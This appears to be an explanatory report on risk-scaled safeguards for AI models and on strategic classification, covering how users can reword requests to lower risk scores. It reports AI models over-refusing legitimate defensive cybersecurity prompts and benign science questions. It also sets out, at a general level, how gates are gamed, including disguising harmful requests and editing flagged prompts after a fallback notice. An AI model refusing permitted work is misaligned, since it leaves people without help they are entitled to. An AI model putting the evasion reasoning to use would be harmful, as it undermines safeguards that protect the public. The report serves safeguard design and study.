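# Risk-scaled AI safeguards when users can game the risk score

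## What is a risk-scaled safeguard, and what counts as gaming it?

A risk-scaled safeguard estimates how dangerous a user's request is and adjusts the AI system's response accordingly. A request that looks safe gets full help. As the estimated risk rises, the system may give a partial answer, hand the request to a weaker model, or refuse. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use these safeguards mostly in "dual-use" fields, where the same knowledge serves both defense and attack. The main ones are cybersecurity and biology.

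The risk estimate depends largely on what the user types, so someone who knows or guesses what raises it can reword a request and still be after the same thing. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification and have studied it in spam filtering, lending and university admissions.

### From request to response

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to patch a product before release would send it, but so would an intruder who has copied someone else's code and wants to break in, so the wording alone doesn't show which of them is asking.

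The request first goes to a risk estimator, typically a smaller AI model that the developer has trained on examples of harmful and harmless requests. The estimator outputs a **risk score**, a learned estimate of how likely or how severe the harm from the request is. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its classifiers to sort security requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and vulnerability finding falls into two of them. Anthropic counts a search for flaws as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them, and as high-risk if other widely available models would miss them. If this request scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, that middling score is reasonable, because the wording of the request does not reveal which kind of flaw the code contains.

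A request can also be unlikely to lead to harm but catastrophic if it does. In the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to withhold real help toward a biological weapon even from a user who is probably doing vaccine research, because the rare bad case would be so harmful. A safeguard that scored only likelihood would allow that request.

A **gate** is the rule that turns the score into a response. The simplest gate is **binary refusal**, in which the operator (the company that runs the system) sets a **threshold**, and requests that score below it get full help while those above it get none. The programmer and the intruder both get full help if the threshold is 0.7 and are both refused if it is 0.5, so the gate is wrong about one of them either way. Helping the intruder is a **false negative**, meaning the gate treats a harmful request as safe. Refusing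 the programmer is a **false positive**, meaning the gate treats a harmless request as risky.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses a **safety margin**, a band of requests that it blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, to catch more of the harmful ones, and that it made this band much larger than in any earlier launch. A better estimator can reduce both errors at once. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent, but gives no matching figure for harmful requests that the classifier missed.

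Under **graded intervention**, the response becomes stronger as the score rises, either in steps or continuously. At a score of 0.6, the model might explain which classes of flaw to look for and how to repair them, but decline to write code that exploits one. Or the system might use a **fallback** and send the request to a less capable model, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes for its coding product. The programmer and the intruder then each get partial help. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* argues for this kind of partial help, using a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework. The person asking may be preparing a holiday display or building explosives, so a yes-or-no decision would either refuse a harmless request or assist a dangerous one.

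### Gaming and honest clarification

**Gaming** means changing how a request looks to the risk estimator without changing its purpose. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example. The number of books in a household correlates with how well the children do at school, so a school could in theory use it to choose pupils. Parents who found out could fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads, which would improve their child's application without changing how well the child would do at school.

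Work in this field distinguishes gaming from improving. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an exam, where cheating and studying hard both raise the grade but only studying changes the student's real qualification. For someone making a request to an AI system, the equivalent of studying is asking for something less dangerous. If the intruder gives up on the break-in and asks how to secure a home network instead, the risk score falls, as it should.

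Honest clarification is a separate case. The programmer might add that the code belongs to her own company and goes on sale next week. Her purpose has not changed, but the operator now has a true and relevant fact, so a well-made score should drop. Anthropic says that in its high-risk category, context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones, specifically who is doing the work and under what authorization. But the intruder can make the programmer's claim just as easily, so it is weak evidence.

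Some models have treated a user's claim to be authorized as a reason to refuse. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 legitimate prompts from a collegiate competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8 percent of the prompts in which students stated their role or authorization, and 11.6 percent of the others. Students may have explained themselves more often when the task was sensitive, so the researchers also removed the authorization from the prompts that had it and kept the tasks the same. Refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts at deception. The three models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of the rate in current systems, but any model faces the same difficulty because anyone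 can make an unsupported claim. One response is to make the claim harder to fake. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, checks who an organization is and what it does before loosening the classifiers for it.

Gaming does not require bad intent, and whether it does damage depends on who does it. A student defender who drops an alarming technical word because it triggers refusals is gaming by the definition above, since the request looks different but has the same purpose. In this case, the gaming corrects the gate's mistake.

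How much gaming happens depends on the **disguise cost**, which is the effort, money, lost quality or exposure involved in changing the score by a given amount. Lost quality is the least obvious of these. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message links to malicious software. Deleting the link makes the message look much more innocent but also makes it useless to him. Similarly, a request vague enough to look harmless may get an answer too vague to use. Exposure matters where an operator reviews traffic afterwards, because every failed attempt leaves a trace. Anthropic promises only that getting past its classifiers is "very costly and high-effort", not that it is impossible.

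### Three kinds of user

The first is the harmless user who scores low. In the competition prompts that Campbell and colleagues studied, no requests for help reading system logs were refused. A gate doesn't hinder these users unless the operator tightens it to catch someone else, in which case it will also stop some harmless users.

Harmless users who score high include the programmer in the running example and a student defending a network. The models refused 12.2 percent of the competition prompts, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. The rate was 30.5 percent for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent for the rest. It was 43.8 percent for prompts about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack. The same problem occurs in biology and chemistry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's score on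 GPQA Diamond, a harmless set of graduate-level science exam questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent when outside testers counted refusals as failures. Those results are from June 2026, before Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards.

Some harmful users can also spend money or effort to look harmless. Anthropic's biology announcement describes sophisticated actors who exploit the ambiguity of the field and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. These actors want help with their tasks and would gain nothing from wrecking the classifier. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) makes the same point about spammers and students who manipulate test scores. This makes their behavior easier to predict than sabotage, because they will disguise themselves only when the benefit is worth more than what they spend.

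Many harmful users lack the skill or patience to disguise themselves, and almost any reasonable gate stops them. The debate over gate design is mainly about the programmer and the well-resourced intruder, because rules tend to hinder both.

### Why a good score can go bad

An estimator can be very accurate on past traffic and still fail after release. The general principle is **Goodhart's law**, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 and applied to central banking. As Goodhart (2006) puts it in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

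*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law, two of which matter most for a gate. The "regressional" one occurs even when nobody tries to game the score. The score and the true risk correlate imperfectly, so some of the lowest scores belong to harmful requests that the estimator got wrong. The "adversarial" one arises when people manipulate the measure for their own aims. Suppose that a certain technical word appears mostly in harmful requests in last year's records, partly because nobody had a reason to avoid it. Once the gate acts on the word, harmful users drop it, while honest professionals who have never thought about the gate keep using it. The word's correlation with harm weakens, and in the worst case the word ends up appearing mostly in honest requests.

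*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows mathematically that the severity of this effect depends on how the gap between the measure and the real goal is distributed. The paper constructs a case of over-optimization in which very large gaps are comparatively common. For a gate, the corresponding worry is a few requests that score far below their true risk, because a harmful user will look for those.

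### The operator moves first

Strategic classification models this as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The operator leads by setting the gate. Each user then observes or guesses at the gate and picks the **best response**, the version of the request that brings the most value after subtracting the disguise cost. An operator who understands this chooses the gate that gives the best result after users have responded, rather than the one that best suits the requests as they stand.

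Hardt and colleagues call the two players Jury and Contestant, and they judge Jury's accuracy against Contestant's original input. By the same standard, an AI safeguard makes a mistake when it lets through a harmful request that the user has convincingly disguised as harmless.

The followers' moves can hurt people who clearly qualified from the start. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) describes a university that relies heavily on a test score. Applicants retake the test to push their scores up, and the university raises its cutoff in response. Students who were already good enough must then make extra effort to meet it. A larger safety margin puts a similar burden on the programmer.

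An operator who keeps the gate secret still has to account for strategic users, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from outcomes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who cannot see the current rule and respond to earlier ones instead.

The central question is whether grading the response reduces both harm and lost help, compared with binary refusal, once users have adapted. Running both gates on a fixed set of recorded requests and counting errors can mislead, because the records don't show how users will adapt. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 recorded requests are harmful. Binary refusal blocks everything that scores above 0.7. The graded gate also refuses above 0.7, but gives only partial help between 0.4 and 0.7. In the records, 19 harmful requests score above 0.7 and one scores below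 0.4. Of the harmless requests, 30 score above 0.7 and 70 score between 0.4 and 0.7. After release, 12 of the 19 harmful users lower their scores to 0.65, the lowest they can manage. For simplicity, the harmless users change nothing.

| | Binary refusal | Graded intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **On the recorded requests** | | |
| Harmful requests refused | 19 | 19 |
| Harmless requests refused | 30 | 30 |
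| Harmless requests given partial help | 0 | 70 |
| **After users adapt** | | |
| Harmful requests given full help | 13 | 1 |
| Harmful requests given partial help | 0 | 12 |

On the recorded requests, the graded gate looks strictly worse because it stops no additional harm and gives 70 honest users only partial help. After users adapt, it denies full help to 12 harmful users who would otherwise have received it. Some of the 12 might not bother to disguise their requests if doing so gets them only partial help. But if the partial answer already contains what they need, the graded gate protects nobody, and the 70 honest users lose full help for no benefit. Whether the graded gate is better depends on how useful partial help is to each kind of user and how much effort a disguise takes, and the records include neither.

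Theory gives some reason to expect a middle option to help. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) let a classifier decline to decide uncertain cases, and found that this can deter manipulation when disguise is difficult but not prohibitively so. The result does not carry over directly to partial answers, because they give the user something, while a person in the model receives nothing when the classifier declines to decide.

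A larger test set would not settle the matter either. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) points out that the system learns from unaltered data but then has to work on data that users have altered in response to it. Fresh traffic collected under one gate has a related flaw, because it contains the disguises that worked against that gate and is not reliable evidence of those another gate would have provoked. A fair comparison has to let users respond anew to each candidate gate. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) does this by comparing a classifier's losses with those the best fixed alternative would have had if it had been in use and people had responded to it.

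## How do current AI systems scale their response to risk?

Developers already use several responses between full help and refusal, and researchers have proposed more. The systems differ in what they score, which may be the request, the answer, or the numbers the model computes internally while writing the answer. They also differ in how they respond to a higher score, such as by switching to a weaker model, removing detail from the answer, or running another check. Both choices affect gaming, because they determine what a user has to disguise and how much the user gains if the disguise works.

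### Fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models, currently Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Most flagged requests go to a model from the less capable Opus line, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Those about biology, chemistry or a narrow set of language model development tasks, such as designing training infrastructure, go to Opus 5. The classifiers also check whatever else the model reads, including files and web search results, so an attached document could trigger a fallback to another model even if the user's message is harmless.

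She then sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus until she switches back. If she turns automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and she can either edit the request or send it to a weaker model herself. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

If the flagged message is still in the conversation when a user returns to Fable, the classifiers may flag it again, and Anthropic says editing it "often helps". This gives the programmer a sensible way around a false positive, but the intruder also learns from the notice that his request crossed the threshold and can edit it in the same way.

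A billing rule makes this kind of trial and error more expensive in some categories. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, language model development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Cybersecurity is exempt, so the intruder pays nothing for a request that the classifiers block before any output. He still pays for what the model reads and writes before a later block, and for any fallback answer from Opus. Extending the charge to cybersecurity would make disguising his requests more expensive, but the programmer would also pay for requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake.

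Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a Fable model's reasoning, rather than sending them to a weaker fallback model. This is plausibly because the weaker model's reasoning would still be useful to someone trying to copy Claude.

The Opus models have their own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a narrow set of higher-risk requests that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 either pass to a less capable model or block. A request that falls back from Fable can therefore trigger another safeguard and go unanswered. Each safeguard has only two outcomes, but several in sequence come closer to graded intervention.

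A fallback from Fable to Opus 4.8 withholds only what Fable can do and Opus 4.8 can't. If Opus 4.8 can find the flaw in the stolen code, the intruder still gets it. He loses only the flaws that Fable alone would have found, which are the kind Anthropic counts as high-risk.

OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement in its coding product, Codex. Automated monitors looked for suspicious cyber activity and routed high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, both now several releases old. The checks initially applied to whole accounts, so a flagged programmer could lose the stronger model even for unrelated work until she verified her identity. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

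According to an OpenAI help article, some models in the later GPT-5.6 series run additional safety checks on some requests about cybersecurity or biology, which takes extra time. The user sees a message explaining this and can either wait or retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

OpenAI applies harsher safeguards to its specialist security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, monitors track a customer's API traffic, and OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. Requests then return an error instead of an answer from a weaker model. An organization that doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier risks losing access for everyone. Because suspicious requests count cumulatively toward suspension, experimenting with ways to disguise harmful requests becomes riskier, but security teams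 whose ordinary work looks suspicious also face a greater risk of suspension.

### Training a model to answer in part

With fallback, the risk score determines which model answers. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, instead changes the content of the answer. The scoring happens during training, so no separate gate has to run when a user sends a request.

The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply. It answers harmless questions directly. If a question touches restricted material, it gives general guidance and leaves out the operational detail. If even that would be unsafe, it declines, gives a short reason and suggests alternatives. In the next stage, the model writes its own replies and receives a reward for each:

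reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A reply that seriously violates OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, a fully compliant reply gets 1, and replies with minor or borderline violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative or a well-explained refusal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model receives the request to find vulnerabilities. A reply with a working exploit scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of common flaws and how to fix them scores 0.6 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.6, so training favors it. The safety penalty discourages minor violations but doesn't rule them out, because a gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small loss of safety. For example,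 a more detailed reply that scores 0.8 and 0.9 gets a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the reward for the fully safe explanation.

The user sees an answer that leaves out some detail, usually with an explanation. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give numbers for the firing specifications, pointed to professional safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

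Scoring the answer makes the safeguard less sensitive to how a user words the request, because an answer contains the same dangerous details however the question was phrased. OpenAI found that its older model o3, which it had trained to refuse, answered the fireworks question in full but refused a blunter request for the same information. Wording still matters when a user states a clear intent to do harm, because OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Such users still have a reason to hide their intent, though hiding it should get them only the general guidance.

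OpenAI tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic and had an AI model grade the replies. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. Because those two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, a second pair that differed only in safety training is a better test of the method. In that pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the safe-completion model offered warnings and alternatives where the other only refused.

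Human reviewers broadly agreed with the AI grader. They compared the controlled pair of models on prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Counting replies only as safe or unsafe would not show this difference.

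*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a smaller change. It makes refusals more explanatory and constructive, but the boundary between answering and refusing stays where it was and is just as sharp.

### Steering by a risk score

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations and derives each next word from them. Activation steering pushes these numbers in a chosen direction while the model is running, for example toward values typical of a refusal. A push of fixed strength affects responses to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so several recent methods set the strength according to a risk score.

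Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, developed one for models that accept images. With such models, the question "How can I make the item in the image?" is harmless next to a picture of a chair and dangerous next to a picture of a bomb. Their system has the model describe the picture in a sentence, adds an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, and lets the model begin a trial reply. It then compares the first three tokens (words or parts of words) of this reply with the way the model usually begins a refusal. The similarity, S, determines the steering strength:

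strength = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the average similarity over 100 calibration examples, and α controls how steeply the strength rises around that average. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, S₀ is 0.712 and α is about 16. A similarity of 0.6 gives a strength of 0.14, while 0.8 gives 0.80. The model then answers the original question, but the system shifts the activations behind the first three tokens:

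new activation = (1 − strength) × old activation + strength × refusal activation

At strength 0 nothing changes, and at strength 1 the refusal activation completely replaces the old one.

A continuous strength does not necessarily produce a continuous range of answers. Park and colleagues set the strength by hand, in steps of 0.2, and recorded how four models replied to one unsafe query and one safe one. Refusals generally began around 0.4 for the unsafe query and 0.6 for the safe one, so a moderate strength can stop an unsafe answer while leaving a safe one intact. But this result comes from a single query of each kind, and the models varied. One refused the unsafe query at 0.2 and another only at 0.6. Most replies went straight from an ordinary answer to a refusal, with an occasional hedging or garbled sentence in between, so to the user this looks much like binary refusal with a threshold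 near the middle of the scale.

Even so, varying the strength with risk preserves performance on harmless requests. When the researchers applied a strength of 0.75 to every request, LLaVA's rate of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 47.2 to 0.8 percent, but its score on a set of school science questions fell from 69.5 to 3.0. When they varied the strength with risk, the rate of harmful answers was 7.6 percent and the science score stayed at 69.5.

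A single score can also miss part of the problem when a prompt involves several kinds of harm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CAM-Steer, which gives each text prompt a separate score for seven kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. Each score stays at zero up to a calibrated boundary, then rises linearly to one. Together, the scores determine the direction in which the system rotates the activations and the angle of the rotation.

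To find the angle, CAM-Steer averages the maximum angles allowed for each kind of harm, weighted by the prompt's scores, and multiplies the result by the highest score. Suppose a prompt scores 0.8 for privacy and 0.2 for financial crime, with maximum angles of 30 and 20 degrees. The weighted average is 28 degrees, so the rotation is 0.8 × 28, or 22.4 degrees. A prompt that scores zero for every kind of harm gets no rotation.

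On the open model Llama-3.1-8B, CAM-Steer raised the share of harmful prompts that received a safe response from 72.4 to 92.7 percent. With a fixed angle instead of a risk-based one, the share was 88.1 percent, so the scaling accounts for only part of the gain. Harmless inputs never triggered steering on Qwen3-8B, but 16.2 percent of them did on Gemma-2-9B, mostly at low strength. Steering can also produce something like a partial answer. Wang and colleagues describe a request involving both self-harm and violence, to which the steered model gave supportive guidance while withholding the dangerous specifics.

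Both of these methods choose the strength before the answer begins. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it token by token. The system learns 800 recurring activation patterns and scores each one by comparing how often responses containing it are harmful with the average for all training responses. Suppose 20 percent of all training responses are harmful, but 60 percent of those containing a certain pattern are. That is halfway between the average and 100 percent, so the pattern's score is 0.5. Whenever this pattern appears, TRACE rotates the activation toward a similar but harmless pattern, in proportion to the score. It does not edit patterns at or below the average.

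TRACE cut the attack success rate from 87.3 to 30.6 percent on one set of prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Qwen3-8B. The refusal rate on prompts that had received safe answers rose only slightly, from 24.8 to 25.4 percent. A constant push toward refusal eliminated the successful attacks but raised that refusal rate to 96.5 percent. TRACE was less effective on Llama-3.1-8B, cutting the attack success rate only from 85.4 to 59.2 percent. In three of the six combinations of model and dataset, the edited text missed one of the researchers' four quality limits.

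TRACE has a separate detector that can stop a response altogether. It estimates the risk added by each token and combines the estimates into a running score that never falls, so harmless text later in the answer can't dilute an earlier warning. If every token adds a risk of 0.1, the score is 0.27 after three tokens and passes the 0.5 threshold at the seventh. The score is continuous, but the detector uses it only to decide whether to stop the response. A long harmless answer has more chances to accumulate risk, and on one of the two datasets most false positives came from the longest fifth of responses.

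None of the three steering methods includes a notice to the user, who may not realize that the system has weakened an answer.

### One score with several thresholds

Operators also differ in how strict they want to be. A general chatbot and a children's service may need different rules for the same answer, but a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" applies one fixed boundary. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to score the severity of a prompt or response from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A prompt that scores 45 is unsafe under the strict and moderate settings but safe under the loose one.

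The researchers tested this on 4,000 examples that human annotators had sorted into five severity levels. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. On prompts, Qwen3Guard, a classifier built for safe-or-unsafe decisions, scored 83.0 under the strict standard but 67.1 under the loose one, even after the researchers chose a new threshold for each. FlexGuard scored 84.0 and 78.3. A score trained on severity therefore carries more usable information than a binary classifier's confidence.

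FlexGuard's risk score is still imprecise. The model learned from another AI model's ratings, which, after correction, agreed with human annotators on 72.1 percent of prompts and 65.1 percent of responses. A safeguard with many narrow risk levels would treat some similar requests differently for no good reason.

FlexGuard also does not scale the response to risk by itself. The operator can move the threshold, but at any given setting each item is classified as either safe or unsafe. An operator could attach a different response to each severity level, but Ding and colleagues did not test this. They warn that people could probe the model to find its decision boundaries, and recommend limiting the number of queries and monitoring for systematic probing.

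### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A cascade applies more checking to traffic that looks riskier. Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computation, and most traffic is harmless, so a lighter check screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a better one. A mistaken flag at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the operator can set the first threshold low.

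Anthropic adopted this design to reduce the cost of its defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that adds almost no expense because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange. The final score combines the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

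In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, or roughly one in a hundred escalated cases. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that examines every exchange.

The improvement in refusals is less clear than the saving in computation. The new refusal rate of 0.05 percent is far below the 0.38 percentage points reported for the older design in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of that design, it refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. An intermediate two-stage system without the probe refused 0.036 percent, slightly less than the final system.

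Users don't notice when Anthropic's cascade escalates to closer scrutiny. They see a normal answer or a refusal, which may arrive partway through an answer because the system keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes. The cascade scales its scrutiny to the risk, but the user still gets either full help or none. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models delay a response, by contrast, the user learns that additional checks are under way.

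### Which mechanisms are graded?

Systems often use a continuous score to make a binary decision, so the table sorts mechanisms by whether the outcome for the user is graded. It also notes whether the people or prompts in the published tests could adapt to the safeguard.

| Mechanism | Response to a higher score | Kind of gate | Could the test users adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Codex fallback | A weaker model answers | Binary, with a softer second outcome | Live users can, but the help articles report no results |
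| *ALTSTEER* | A more constructive refusal | Binary, with a softer second outcome | Not assessed here |
| Safe completions | Less operational detail | Graded | No, sampled ChatGPT prompts |
| Park and colleagues' steering | A stronger push toward refusal | Graded in strength, nearly binary in effect | No, existing benchmarks and attacks |
| CAM-Steer | A larger rotation toward safe content | Graded | No, benchmark prompts |
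| TRACE editing | Larger edits to individual tokens | Graded | No, benchmark prompts |
| FlexGuard | A flag above the chosen threshold | Binary, with an adjustable threshold | No, labeled examples |
| Anthropic's cascade | More checking, then refusal | Binary | Yes, human attackers |

Some of the benchmarks contain deliberate attacks, but these were written before the safeguard existed or without access to it. A low attack success rate therefore shows only that the estimator recognizes existing ways of disguising a risky request.

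Anthropic's cascade is the exception because its testers could change their approach after each failure. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. But the cascade ultimately either refuses a request or allows it, so the strongest evidence from users who adapt doesn't cover graded responses.

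## What happens to a yes-or-no gate when users adapt?

Once users adapt, a yes-or-no gate lets in some harmful requests that it would have refused in their original wording. The operator can often keep them out by setting a stricter threshold, but honest users near the threshold then have to work for help they would otherwise have received without extra effort. If disguising a request is easy enough, no threshold works.

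### The strategic classification model

The model grew out of spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who makes the easiest changes that will get a message through. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the filter is fixed first and the spammer responds after seeing it. Hardt and colleagues extended the idea to anyone who wants a favorable decision, including people who deserve one.

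Applied to an AI safeguard, their model uses four symbols:

- x is a request in its original wording, and y is any version the user could send instead.
- h(x) is the truth about the request, 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful.
- f(y) is the gate's decision, 1 for full help and 0 for refusal.
- c(x, y) is the cost function, which gives the disguise cost of sending y in place of x. Sending the original costs nothing.

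If full help is worth 1 to the user, the best response, written Δ(x), is

Δ(x) = the version y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

A user whose request already passes leaves it alone. Otherwise, he finds the cheapest version that passes and sends it if the disguise costs less than 1. If it costs 1 or more, he sends the original and accepts the refusal. (Hardt and colleagues score the outcomes as +1 and −1, so their users will pay anything below 2.)

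The operator chooses the gate f that maximizes

payoff = the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

This is the share of requests that the gate decides correctly after users have altered them, where the correct decision depends on the original request. The formula counts both kinds of error as equally bad, which would be a poor fit for biological weapons. Dalvi and colleagues let the operator weight each kind separately. The formula also leaves out the burden on honest users of getting through the gate.

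### A worked example

Braverman and Garg give a numerical example that carries over to requests. Each request has a score from 1 to 100 for how safe it looks, the reverse of a risk score. Requests at 50 or above are harmless, and the rest are harmful. Full help is worth 1 to a user, and disguising a request takes effort equal to 1/3 for each point it adds to the score. A user will therefore add one or two points but not three, because the effort would then equal the value of the help.

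A threshold of 50 would be perfect if nobody altered anything. Once users adapt, a harmful user at 49 pays 1/3 to reach 50, one at 48 pays 2/3, and both get full help. A threshold of 52 keeps them out, because even the user at 49 would now need three points. But harmless users at 50 and 51 no longer pass either, and they have to pay 2/3 and 1/3 to get in. The same arithmetic gives the results for the neighboring thresholds:

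| Threshold | Harmful requests that get in | Harmless requests refused | What harmless users pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Those at 48 and 49 | None | Nothing |
| 51 | Those at 49 | None | 1/3 at 50 |
| 52 | None | None | 2/3 at 50, 1/3 at 51 |
| 53 | None | Those at 50 | 2/3 at 51, 1/3 at 52 |

The operator can therefore counter gaming by setting the threshold above the true dividing line by exactly the number of points users are willing to add to their scores. A threshold of 53 is too high, because it refuses harmless users who don't find it worthwhile to raise their scores enough to get in.

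Braverman and Garg define a gate's efficiency as its accuracy minus the "cost of strategy", which is the amount harmless users spend. With one request at each score, the stricter threshold of 52 decides every request correctly with a cost of strategy of 0.01 per request, so its efficiency is 0.99. With the threshold of 50, harmless users spend nothing but only 98 of 100 requests are decided correctly, so its efficiency is slightly lower, at 0.98.

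That ranking depends on how many honest users are near the threshold. Suppose there are ten harmless requests at 50 and ten at 51, but still only one harmful request at 48 and one at 49. Moving the threshold from 50 to 52 now prevents two errors but puts a total burden of 10 on honest users, so the looser gate is more efficient. If there were no harmless requests at 50 or 51, leaving a gap between the harmful and harmless scores, the stricter threshold would put no burden on honest users. In *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024) present algorithms designed to find the widest such gap, which limits both the gate's errors and the number of times users disguise themselves. Dual-use fields are unlikely to have a wide gap, because much legitimate work closely resembles harmful work.

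### What the gate should measure

Requests differ in many ways, so the operator also has to decide what the scale should measure. Hardt and colleagues solve this for costs that they call separable. In the simplest case, every version of a request has a price g, and changing x into y costs the difference:

c(x, y) = max(0, g(y) − g(x))

The operator can then provably do no better than a single threshold on g. The gate should therefore measure how hard a request's features are to fake, which may not match how strongly those features indicate harm. Features that users can change effortlessly get no weight, even if they predicted harm well in past data.

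In the spam example, a filter that accounts for how hard each feature is for spammers to change gives a missing link ten times the weight of an equivalent change in word count. The counterpart for an AI safeguard would be to give less weight to vocabulary and more to what the user would receive.

The algorithm sets the threshold using labeled examples in their original form. For each candidate threshold, it works out which requests would get through after users had made the effort to disguise them, counts the errors, and keeps the threshold with the fewest. The table above shows the same calculation done by hand.

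### When a stricter threshold fails

A stricter threshold works only if it falls within the scale. In the 1-to-100 example, the operator needs a threshold of at least 49 + 1/k to keep out the harmful user at 49, where k is the cost of each point. That minimum is 52 when k is 1/3, and it reaches 100, the top of the scale, when k is 1/51.

The gate is still perfectly accurate at that point, but it is very hard on harmless users. A harmless user at 50 must spend 50/51 of what the help is worth. With one request at each score, the 51 harmless users together spend 25 to obtain help worth 51. If the cost per point falls further, to 1/60, harmful users with scores from 41 to 49 can also reach 100, and the operator must either admit all nine or refuse everyone.

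Braverman and Garg illustrate this failure with an example that has only two scores. Half of all requests are harmful and score 1, the other half are harmless and score 2, and raising a score from 1 to 2 takes 0.5 units of effort. If the gate requires a 2, every harmful user raises their score and gets in. If it requires only a 1, they get in without any effort. If it refuses everybody, it wrongly refuses all the harmless users. Each of these gates gets half its decisions wrong.

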